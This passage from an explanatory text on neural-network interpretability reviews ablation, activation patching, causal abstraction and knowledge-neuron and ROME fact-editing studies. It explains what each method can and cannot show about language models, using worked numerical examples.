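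### When removing a neuron changes nothing

In the earlier network whose output is the larger of A and B, zeroing either neuron alone changes nothing, but zeroing both takes the average output from 9 to 0. Testing neurons in pairs would reveal this redundancy, but a layer of 10,000 neurons contains about 50 million pairs. *Cumulative ablation* is a compromise that requires far fewer tests. The researcher ranks the neurons, removes them one after another without restoring any, and records the accuracy after each step. In the larger-of-two network, accuracy stays flat after the first removal and falls sharply after the second. The curve depends on the ranking, because if two interchangeable neurons are ranked far apart, their redundancy stays hidden until the second one is removed.

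*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) ranked neurons by measures of how much each one's output reveals about the class. Ablation did less harm in deeper layers. This would be expected if neurons there overlap more, but the experiment doesn't establish that explanation. How well the measures tracked importance depended on the network's activation function. The paper concludes that quantities calculated from individual neurons are not enough to explain the network's behavior.

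In the larger-of-two network, B does the same thing whether or not A is present. In other networks, the remaining parts change what they do when one is removed. *The Hydra Effect* illustrates this with an output y = x + f, where unit x copies the input. In *self-repair*, with an input of 7, f is 0 while x works normally and 7 when x is zeroed, so y stays at 7 because a backup has taken over. In *erasure*, f is always −x, so y is 0 with or without x because a later unit cancels it. Ablating x doesn't change y in either case, so the researcher has to record how the later units respond as well as the final output.

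The same paper did this in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts about facts. It compared two quantities for each layer. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's preferred token, with everything else held constant. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when a researcher ablates the layer and lets later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it ought to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input they use.

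In the examples examined closely, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more. Some late layers that normally lowered the preferred token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a researcher who measured only the output would see about 30% of the layer's contribution. *Dropout*, a training method that switches units off at random and so encourages networks to work without them, can't explain this compensation because the model was trained without it.

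Rushing and Nanda found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the gap between the two measures. If a head contributes 0.5 to the output and removing it lowers the output by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied too much between tokens for a standard correction to work. On some tokens, the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the shrinking divisor, an arithmetic effect that involves no backup unit.

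Some of the mechanisms that seem to be backups may not be, which would partly explain why networks have them despite never suffering such damage in use. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined seven families of language models with nothing ablated. In five of them, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The *cosine similarity* between neighbouring layers' contributions, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, averaged about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second removes about a fifth of the first.

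When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. Ablating a layer should therefore also remove the correction, making the net loss smaller than the layer's own contribution. This closely resembles the erasure example, but it can't explain all self-repair, because the pattern is absent from GPT-2, where researchers first described backup heads.

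### The sentiment neuron

The best-known neuron in a language model is probably the one in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). The network had learned to predict the text of product reviews, and one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A simple threshold on this unit classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. According to the paper, the small difference suggests that this unit contains nearly all the network's information about sentiment.

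This doesn't follow. The comparison shows that the other 4,095 units add little once the classifier has the sentiment neuron, but not how much information about sentiment they contain on their own. In the two-neuron network, B adds nothing to a probe that already has A, even though B contains the same information.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment neuron and found that the classifier did only marginally worse, and in some cases may have done better. A classifier using 100 random neurons also outperformed the sentiment neuron. Comparing 100 neurons with one is uneven, but the result does show that information about sentiment was available in many places. They also found that the network's final activations were particularly sensitive to the end of a text, so they should be used with caution to judge a whole review.

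These results refute the claim that the neuron is the only place the network represents sentiment. They leave open whether the network uses the neuron, because a classifier's accuracy, like a probe's, doesn't show what the network itself uses. The 2017 paper provides better evidence that it does. When researchers held the neuron at a positive or negative value while the network wrote reviews, the reviews came out positive or negative to match. The neuron can apparently influence the sentiment of the text, even though a classifier can manage without it.

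Later work mostly looks for sentiment in combinations of neurons. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, found that a single direction in activation space captures most of the sentiment signal across a range of models, and confirmed that intervening on this direction changes the output. If such a direction draws equally on 100 neurons, switching one off removes only a hundredth of the signal and will almost certainly produce a null result.

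### When removing a neuron breaks everything

Large effects are easier to obtain than small ones, but just as easy to misread. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the processor in an early Atari games console, a chip that engineers already understand completely. The researchers used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors, treated three video games as behaviours, and disabled the transistors one at a time.

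Many of these lesions stopped all three games, which shows only that the chip can't run without those transistors. Others stopped just one game, such as Donkey Kong, but the disabled transistors weren't specific to that game. Each performs a small step in a general operation that one game used and the other two didn't. A part can therefore seem specific to one behaviour because too few behaviours were tested.

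Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, report perhaps the most dramatic ablation of this kind in language models. They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and a second language, and looked for neurons that were among the most active in their part of the network on all four. (They count each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention layers.) Then they zeroed the top of the list. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 90 of these "keystone" neurons, 0.0072% of the total, had the following effect:

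| Accuracy | General knowledge | Mathematics | Multilingual | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| 90 keystone neurons removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equally many random neurons removed | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% |

Random removal brought all four scores to zero only when it reached nearly 10% of the neurons. Mathematics and code had already fallen to zero at 3%, so the higher figure reflects the most resilient test. But even 3% is about 43,000 neurons, so the difference is still very large. Ji and colleagues also ruled out some more mundane explanations. Removing neurons with unusually large weights did far less damage, and so did removing random neurons from any one type of weight matrix.

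This model clearly needs these neurons, but the scores don't show what it needs them for. The general knowledge test is multiple choice with four options, so a model that knew nothing and guessed would score about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. In Qwen3-8B, all four scores also fell to zero, but the model could still predict ordinary web text fairly well. Its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 15.74 to 19.53, while the Llama model's rose from 11.78 to 522. "Collapse" therefore seems to cover at least two different conditions. Neither shows that the neurons contain knowledge or mathematical skill, because anything that stopped a model from giving usable answers would also reduce all four scores to zero.

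Replacing the keystone activations with their averages destroyed performance as thoroughly as setting them to zero, so the unnaturalness of zero doesn't fully explain the damage. Ji and colleagues conclude that the exact value at each token matters. This is hard to reconcile with their observation that keystone neurons vary unusually little between tokens, because holding a nearly constant neuron at its average should change little. One possible explanation is that the replacement values ignored sign, as the averages used to select the neurons did. A neuron that is normally at −5 would then have been held at +5.

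### Better controls

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used a stricter random control. They studied "Rosetta neurons", each of which has a counterpart in a separately trained model. The two neurons are each other's closest match across the same texts. In Pythia-160M, they zeroed the 2,672 neurons (of 36,864) that had a counterpart in GPT-2. For comparison, they zeroed five random draws of 2,672 other neurons, each with the same distribution across layers. Removing the Rosetta neurons worsened the model's predictions sharply, and disproportionately to their small share of the network.

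Matching by layer matters because a neuron's position affects how much damage removing it can do. But it doesn't control for how active the neurons are. If Rosetta neurons are typically more active than the others, part of the difference could come from removing more signal. Matching on average activity as well, or using mean ablation, would help isolate this effect. The experiment also covers only one small model, and it shows that these neurons matter for predicting text in general without showing what any of them does.

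Random controls can't show that units matter for one task in particular, because removing units that matter for every task, such as the keystone neurons, will always do more damage than removing random ones. A researcher also needs to remove the units chosen for a different task and compare the effects. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for *circuits*, the sets of units that researchers identify as responsible for a task. They used five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions.

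Li and Subramani used an automated method to estimate every unit's importance on each of 1,000 examples of a task, keeping the top 10% for each example. The task's circuit consisted of the units kept for at least half of the examples. They built one circuit from large components (attention heads and whole blocks of neurons) and another from single neurons, then zeroed the units in each circuit and measured accuracy on new examples.

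| | Large components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's important units that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The component circuits passed the usual test on most tasks, since removing them hurt performance more than removing random components of the same number and type. But removing the circuit for a different task hurt performance almost as much. Circuits for different tasks shared many components, mostly whole blocks of neurons that seem necessary for nearly any task. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but they included only a small fraction of what the model used on a typical example. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

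One exception was the task of working out which of two people received something, where removing the neuron circuit didn't affect accuracy at all. The circuits found also depended heavily on the method used to estimate importance. Two methods produced component circuits for the same task with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.23, while the circuits one of those methods produced for different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. Anyone claiming to have found "the circuit" for a task therefore needs to specify the method as well as the size of the units.

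Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found similar specificity for single neurons in six larger models. They sorted 46 tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Disabling the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same group and by 2.5% on tasks in other groups. The result was similar whether they replaced the neurons' activations with zeros, averages or activations from an altered version of the problem. Some tasks within a group are closely related, such as arithmetic in different formats, which probably raises the 25.9% figure. The separation was weaker for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9% within the group and 2.0% outside it.

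Testing 46 tasks protects against the Donkey Kong mistake much better than testing three would. The results support the claim that these neurons matter more for some kinds of task than for others. They don't show what calculation any of the neurons performs. For example, a neuron that helps with both addition and logic could be doing something that both require.

### Did the network have to learn the unit?

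Even a perfect ablation tests only the finished network. In the first two-neuron network, A and B carry the same signal, but only A affects the output. Zeroing A makes the output 0 on every input, and no control would change that result, so A is necessary in this network. But if somebody trained the network again with A held at zero from the start, training would raise the weight on B from 0 to 1, and the new network would add just as well as the old one, so A is not necessary for learning to add.

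Ablation can also make a unit seem less important than it was. A unit might help a network learn something early in training and become redundant once other units have developed, so ablating it at the end would show no effect. Researchers have ablated class-selective units and induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated sequences), but the most interesting claims about both concern whether the network needed them during training, and testing those claims requires new training runs.

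## What does replacing a neuron's activity with that from another input show?

To complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a language model needs the information that the landmark is the Colosseum, that the sentence is in English, and that the next word should be a place. Ablating a neuron removes whatever it contributes to any of these, so a wrong answer afterwards doesn't show which information the model lost.

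*Activation patching* is more selective than ablation. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves a unit's activation, then runs the model on another prompt and overwrites the unit's activation with the saved value. Only information that differs between the prompts can change. If the second prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" finds units that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds units that deal with the language. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends the method over ablation in most situations. Resample ablation is the same method with the saved value taken from a random prompt.

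### One patch in numbers

These are invented logits for the two landmark prompts. The patch replaces the output of one attention head.

| Run | "Rome" | "Paris" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: "The Colosseum is in" | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Altered: "The Louvre is in" | 9 | 13 | −4 |
| Altered, with the head's clean output | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Clean, with the head's altered output | 13 | 9 | 4 |

Copying the head's clean output into the altered run restores

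(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (1 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 50%

of the gap between the two runs. Copying its altered output into the clean run moves the difference from 6 to 4, which removes only 20% of the gap.

Researchers usually work with logits because probabilities distort the size of an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can mislead too. A patch that merely damaged the model might leave the logits for both cities at 9. The difference would rise from −4 to 0, which counts as restoring 40% of the gap, although the logit for "Rome" would still be 9. It therefore helps to check each logit separately. Here the logit for "Rome" rises from 9 to 12, which is better evidence that the head carries information about the landmark.

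### Sufficient or necessary?

*Denoising* means patching a clean value into the altered run, which tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* means patching an altered value into the clean run, which tests whether the clean value is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

Denoising and noising can give very different results. In the earlier larger-of-two network, denoising finds both A and B, while noising them one at a time may find neither. If a later neuron instead activates only when A and B are both active, denoising A alone does nothing, because B still has its altered value, but noising either neuron breaks the behaviour. A head that restores 50% of the gap when denoised but removes only 20% when noised looks more like the larger-of-two case, so something else in the model probably carries some of the same information.

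Restoring a neuron's activation can be "sufficient" to recover an output even when the model needs other units to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean activation brings back "Prize", but only because that activation already contains the result of the head's copying. Noising shows that the head is necessary as well. Patching also can't find the units that handle what the two prompts have in common, because that information is already in place.

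Ordinary patching doesn't show whether a unit affects the output directly or through another unit. *Path patching* can separate these routes because it changes the input to one chosen later unit and leaves the input to every other unit unchanged.

### How much of an effect passes through a unit?

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used patching to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In their example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is 13.1. They define three effects of changing the word, each as a proportional change in this ratio:

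| Effect | Word in the prompt | Unit's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Total | man | as for "man" |
| Direct | man | as for "nurse" |
| Indirect | nurse | as for "man" |

The total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. The indirect effect is the part that passes through the unit, and measuring it takes a single patch. The direct effect is what remains when the unit can't respond to the new word. (In *The Hydra Effect*, the cause was the ablation of a layer, so "direct effect" meant something different there.)

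Across 2,873 prompts, the average total effect in the small version of GPT-2 was 112. In the same network with random weights it was 0.12, so the bias came from training. Patching 4% of the neurons had as large an effect as patching all of them, because many of the other 96% pushed the ratio the other way.

Vig and colleagues also conclude that neurons work together synergistically, because the effects of patching each neuron separately add up to only 4.0, compared with 112 for patching all of them at once. Much of this gap may come from the way they measured the effect. Suppose that ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.6, whatever the others do. Each has an effect of 0.6, so the separate effects add up to 6, but together the neurons multiply the ratio by about 110, an effect of 109. On the logit scale, their separate contributions would add up to the combined effect.

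### Testing a whole algorithm

Researchers often have the more detailed hypothesis that a network follows a particular algorithm, with certain neurons holding each intermediate result. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general theory for testing this. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same result as making the corresponding change in the network.

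Their worked example is a network that sees two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, then compares the two answers. Consider these inputs:

- Base: pentagon, pentagon; triangle, square. Only the left pair matches, so the output is "false".
- Source: square, pentagon; triangle, triangle. Only the right pair matches, so the output is again "false".

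An *interchange intervention* runs the base input but replaces one intermediate result with the one from the source input. If the algorithm takes its answer about the right pair from the source, it has two matching pairs and outputs "true". In the network, the researcher then copies the activations of the neurons that are thought to hold this answer from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should also output "true". This is a demanding prediction because neither input produces "true" by itself.

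*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It needs a baseline, because a swap that has no effect on the network will still count as a match whenever the algorithm predicts no change. Intermediate results often involve many neurons, so *distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns directions in activation space along which swaps have the predicted result, and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged.

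Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a hypothesis by making every swap that should not matter if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that unit A checks whether the first number in a list is above 3, unit B does the same for the second number, and unit D checks whether either condition holds. Then A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since the first number is above 3 in both.

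The resampling procedure starts at the output and works back towards the input. For each unit in the hypothesis, it picks a random input that has the same value as the current input for the variable the unit supposedly represents. Parts of the network that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get their activations from any random input. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains.

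Redwood, an AI safety research group, used this kind of replacement to test explanations of induction heads in a small language model. A simple account of the heads recovered 35% of the model's performance. Expanding the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens and to include several other pathways raised this to 86%. For a network that checks whether parentheses balance, separate claims scored 88% and 84%, but combining them into a more specific hypothesis lowered the score to 72%.

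A high score can still be misleading. Scrubbing can't tell apart two properties that always occur together in the data, and it can favour a hypothesis that leaves out units that hurt performance. As Geiger and colleagues note, it also never changes a variable in the algorithm to test whether the network's behaviour changes to match. One of the method's authors later commented that "it makes your explanations look bad", that they thought the explanations deserved this, and that these results led the team to abandon interpretability research.

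### Scores on a shared benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which teams submitted methods to a common benchmark. In the track on finding circuits, the organisers replaced the activity outside each submitted circuit with activity from a different input, then measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained. They repeated this for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. On a scale where 0 means the circuits match the full model, random circuits scored about 0.7. The best methods scored between 0 and 0.11 on everything except the hardest science questions, where the best score was 0.18.

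Another score measured how well circuits performed, whether or not they matched the full model. A perfect copy of the model would score about 1, but the best submission scored 2.43 for GPT-2 on a task of identifying who receives an object. Its circuits must have favored the right answer more strongly than the full model did, presumably because they left out units that work against that answer. Neither score produced a clear winner.

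The other track was about finding variables, and its measure was interchange intervention accuracy. One team submitted two extensions of DAS that used nonlinear functions during training. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, later tested a method on the same benchmark that learns from the model's own answers, so it doesn't need a complete algorithm or a list of correct ones. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers:

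| | Position of the right option | Carrying the one in addition | A city's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 33% | 26% | – |
| Whole activation vector | 46% | 35% | 47% |
| DAS | 77% | 54% | 58% |
| DAS with a simple nonlinearity | – | 53% | 70% |
| DAS with an extra nonlinear layer | 81% | – | 70% |
| Muratore and Mathis | 80% | 52% | – |

Muratore and Mathis found that their method and DAS performed about equally well when given the same data and amount of training. Their method did worse than DAS on facts about cities. On carrying the one in addition, every method in the table fails on at least a third of the swaps, even at the best layer.

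Swapping the whole vector scores poorly partly because it copies other information along with the variable. For example, it may copy the right option's letter when the test concerns only that option's position.

Muratore and Mathis also found a problem with training directions on correct answers. They took 111 pairs of science questions in which Gemma 2 2B got the source question wrong. Swapping activity along directions trained on the model's own answers transferred its wrong answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for directions trained on correct answers. Yet the directions trained on correct answers scored slightly higher on the benchmark, 71.5% against 70.0%. Directions can therefore score higher because they fit the task better, even when they fit the model less well.

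### Patches that create an apparent cause

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) objects that patching along a direction can change the output in the expected way even if the network doesn't use that direction. Suppose that neuron X is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones but has no effect on the output. Neuron Y is 0 for every review, and the output equals Y, so whether a review is positive doesn't affect the output.

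Suppose a researcher patches the sum X + Y from a positive review into a negative one, while keeping the difference X − Y unchanged. The sum must be 1 and the difference −1, so X becomes 0 and Y becomes 1. The output rises from 0 to 1, which makes the sum look like the network's sentiment variable. However, X carried the information about sentiment while Y affected the output, and only the patch connected them. Copying the activity of both neurons from the positive review leaves the output at 0.

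Makelov and colleagues found this in a language model completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". They used DAS to find a direction in one layer that seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions to be common in layers of this kind, where many combinations of neurons cancel out before reaching the output. The problem is less likely in the residual stream, where they found a direction for the same information that held up in further experiments.

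Wu and colleagues dispute this interpretation in a 2024 reply. What counts as a dormant pathway is at least somewhat debatable. In the example, X + Y and X − Y both affect the output, so one could also say that the network has two active pathways whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this description but find it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs. Either way, the patch doesn't show that the layer as a whole affects the answer.

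In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove a general version of this point. For small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation vector add up to the effect of patching the whole vector. Patching X + Y changes the output by 1 and patching X − Y changes it by −1, for a total of 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In a real example, patching the sentiment direction from Tigges and colleagues scored 109.8% at its best layer, on a scale where patching the whole state scores 100%.

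Training often selects for this excess. The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding larger effects, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, it produced a direction that moved the model's judgement of film reviews three times as far as replacing the whole review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

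Their safeguard is to report the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. If patching the whole state has no effect, a large effect from patching one direction is poor evidence that the network uses that direction. If the two effects match, that isn't proof either, especially if the researcher trained the direction to make them match. Another check is to remove the part of the direction that later weights ignore, then patch again. In the example, this leaves only Y, which is the same for both reviews, so the effect disappears.

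### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS can only rotate the activation space before swapping values, while a nonlinear map can rearrange it more freely. Arad and colleagues cite work by Sutter and colleagues (2025) showing that nonlinear maps can potentially find any variable, including ones that aren't in the model. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, a sufficiently flexible map can calculate the desired variable from the pattern and then produce a replacement pattern that gives the desired output. An unrestricted map can therefore make almost any algorithm fit almost any network, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself.

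This makes the gains from nonlinear methods in the contest hard to interpret. The simpler version did about as well as the more flexible one, which is somewhat reassuring, but both still need further controls. Muratore and Mathis used only linear maps for this reason. Even linear maps aren't completely safe, since Sutter and colleagues found that their interchange accuracy sometimes exceeds the network's own accuracy on the task.

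As with probes, it helps to compare the result with randomized networks and to test on a different kind of input. Muratore and Mathis trained directions for the position of the right option on questions with one set of labels, then changed the labels without retraining. Swaps worked every time with lowercase letters but less than half the time when the base question used digits, although the model still answered 95% of such questions correctly. The directions carry the option's position, but the model must also be using something else when the labels are digits.

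### Activations that no input produces

Like resample ablation, patching can combine realistic activations in ways that no real input would. In the example with X and Y, no review makes X equal to 0 or Y equal to 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe work by Grant and colleagues (2026) showing that interventions can push a network into such unfamiliar states and activate hidden pathways.

Using two prompts that differ in only one respect reduces the mismatch, because most activations are already the same. Researchers can also measure how far the patched activations lie from those on real inputs, but they would need to record how later units respond to tell whether the mismatch matters. Even a small mismatch can matter if it activates a normally inactive neuron, and a large one is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers.

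Patching every position in a layer avoids the problem, provided that the prompts have the same length and later layers take input only from that layer. The rest of the run is then identical to an ordinary run on the source prompt, which makes this a useful check that the patching code works. To find out which unit matters, however, the researcher has to patch only part of the layer, and the mismatch becomes possible again.

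## Do particular neurons store particular facts?

When a language model completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin", the answer has to come from its weights. According to the *knowledge neuron thesis*, a handful of neurons hold each such fact, and changing those neurons changes the fact. This is a stronger claim than saying the neurons affect the answer. If they hold the fact about Dublin, they shouldn't matter much for unrelated facts, and they should be the same neurons however someone words the question.

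The idea that particular neurons store particular facts comes from the structure of language models. Each layer contains attention heads and a block of neurons called an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron). A neuron's incoming weights determine which patterns activate it, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. A neuron could therefore work like a dictionary entry, with the incoming weights as the headword (the *key*) and the outgoing weights as the definition (the *value*).

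### How researchers find knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such neurons in BERT, a model that fills in a blank in a sentence. They scored its MLP neurons with *integrated gradients*:

score = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, and P(αw̄) is the probability of the correct answer when a researcher holds the neuron at a fraction α of that activation. P′ is the slope, or how fast the probability changes with the activation. The researcher raises the neuron from zero to its normal activation, measures the slope at each step and adds up the results. Dai and colleagues used 20 steps.

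Adding up the slopes of a curve gives its total rise, so for a single neuron this score equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is the effect of zero ablation. If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.15. The score measures the neuron's influence on the answer, and a neuron can influence the answer without storing the fact.

For each fact, Dai and colleagues kept the high-scoring neurons shared by most wordings of the question. They adjusted the cutoff for "most" until the facts in each relation, such as "capital of", had between two and five neurons on average. The small overall average of 4.13 neurons per fact is therefore partly a product of the procedure. The overlap between facts is more informative, since two facts of the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with only 0.09 for facts of different relations.

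Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average. These neurons were chosen by a score that favours neurons whose removal lowers this probability, so the result mostly confirms that the scoring worked. Doubling the neurons' activations raised the probability by 31.17%. This is a somewhat better test, because the score is based only on activations between zero and their normal values. The same interventions on neurons chosen for high activation changed the probability by less than 2%.

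Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts. They changed each neuron's outgoing weights by subtracting the representation of the old answer and adding eight times that of the new one. The new answer became the model's top choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. But they didn't choose random neurons that were as active as the others, and changing the outgoing weights of a barely active neuron has little effect.

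The best evidence of specificity in "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" is for relations, such as place of birth, rather than single facts. Erasing the outgoing weights of 20 neurons associated with that relation roughly doubled the model's perplexity on birthplaces but raised it by only 1.1% on other relations.

### From tracing a fact to editing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) started with whole layers instead of single neurons. Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of denoising in which the altered run uses random noise instead of a second prompt. The model normally completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", but usually fails to when the researchers add noise to the representation of "The Space Needle". They then restore one internal state at a time and measure how far the probability of "Seattle"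 recovers.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs there recovered 1.6.

A restored state may only be passing on the result of earlier computation, as in the "Nobel Peace" example. To test whether the MLPs contributed to the answer, Meng and colleagues restored a state in an early layer while freezing later MLP outputs at their noisy values. The early state then lost its effect, so the middle MLPs must help turn the subject's name into the answer. From this, the researchers hypothesised that those MLPs store facts about the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence.

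They tested the hypothesis by writing new facts into one MLP, with a method called *ROME* (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a table that turns each key k into a value Wk. Suppose that the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), that W turns it into (3, 1), and that a value of (5, 2) would make the model answer "Paris". Adding (2, 1) to the first column of W produces the new value and leaves the output for the key (0, 1) unchanged. Real keys overlap, so ROME uses the formula

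Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ,

where C records how keys vary together in ordinary text and Λ is proportional to the difference between the new value and the old one. This is the change that disturbs other keys least.

ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in essentially every test on GPT-2 XL, and in 96.4% of reworded prompts. With knowledge neurons edited instead, the new answer was more likely in only 28.7% of tests, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model. ROME's edits worked best on new wordings when made in the middle layers, where the tracing effects were largest on average. Meng and colleagues took this match as confirmation that the model stores facts there.

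### Does tracing predict where an edit works?

The average layer that tracing identifies can match the average layer where editing works best, even if tracing doesn't show where to edit any particular fact. Suppose tracing identifies layer 3 for one fact and layer 9 for another, while both are easiest to edit at layer 6. The average traced layer is also 6, but a researcher who relied on tracing would edit the wrong layer both times.

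Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore made the comparison fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, could complete correctly, and used ROME to edit each one at nine layers. For each fact and layer, they recorded the share of the lost probability that tracing recovered and the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger.

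At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

The main test had little variation left for tracing to explain, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, including how well edits carried over to rewordings. They also tried other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of its larger contributions was on the task of recovering the right answer from a noisy prompt, which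 is almost the same as tracing.

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing answers a different question from editing, not that tracing is wrong. In their view, tracing finds where the model's activations carry information about the fact, whereas editing depends on where a change to the weights will alter the answer, and these can be different places in the model.

### Would a successful edit prove storage?

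On the input (3, 4), the two-neuron network outputs the sum, 7. Suppose a researcher adds a neuron that activates only on this input and raises the output by 2. The network now outputs 9 for (3, 4), and its other outputs don't change. By the usual standards this is a perfect edit, but the new neuron can't have stored the old answer, because it didn't exist when the network gave that answer. The original calculation still produces 7, and the new neuron adds 2 to it.

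Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME may do something similar, with a change in one layer overriding information the model has built up across several others. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer *could* hold the fact, but not that it held the fact before the edit. Erasing a fact also fails to show that the layer stored it if the edit works by suppressing the answer.

The side effects of an edit can show what it changed. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, used ROME to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Meng and colleagues had already noted that each direction needs its own edit, and the model may store the two separately. It is harder to explain in this way why a model edited to recommend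 a lawyer for a toothache still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". The edit had apparently attached the new answer to the word "toothache" rather than to its meaning.

Some researchers think the remedy is to locate facts more precisely. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Precise Localization of Memories* that causal tracing focuses on the subject and neglects the relation. After an edit that changes the next Olympic host city to Los Angeles, for example, the model may start answering "Los Angeles" to other questions about the Olympics. Their method, FiNE, scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by how strongly its outgoing weights favour the current answer, then edits only the top-scoring neurons.

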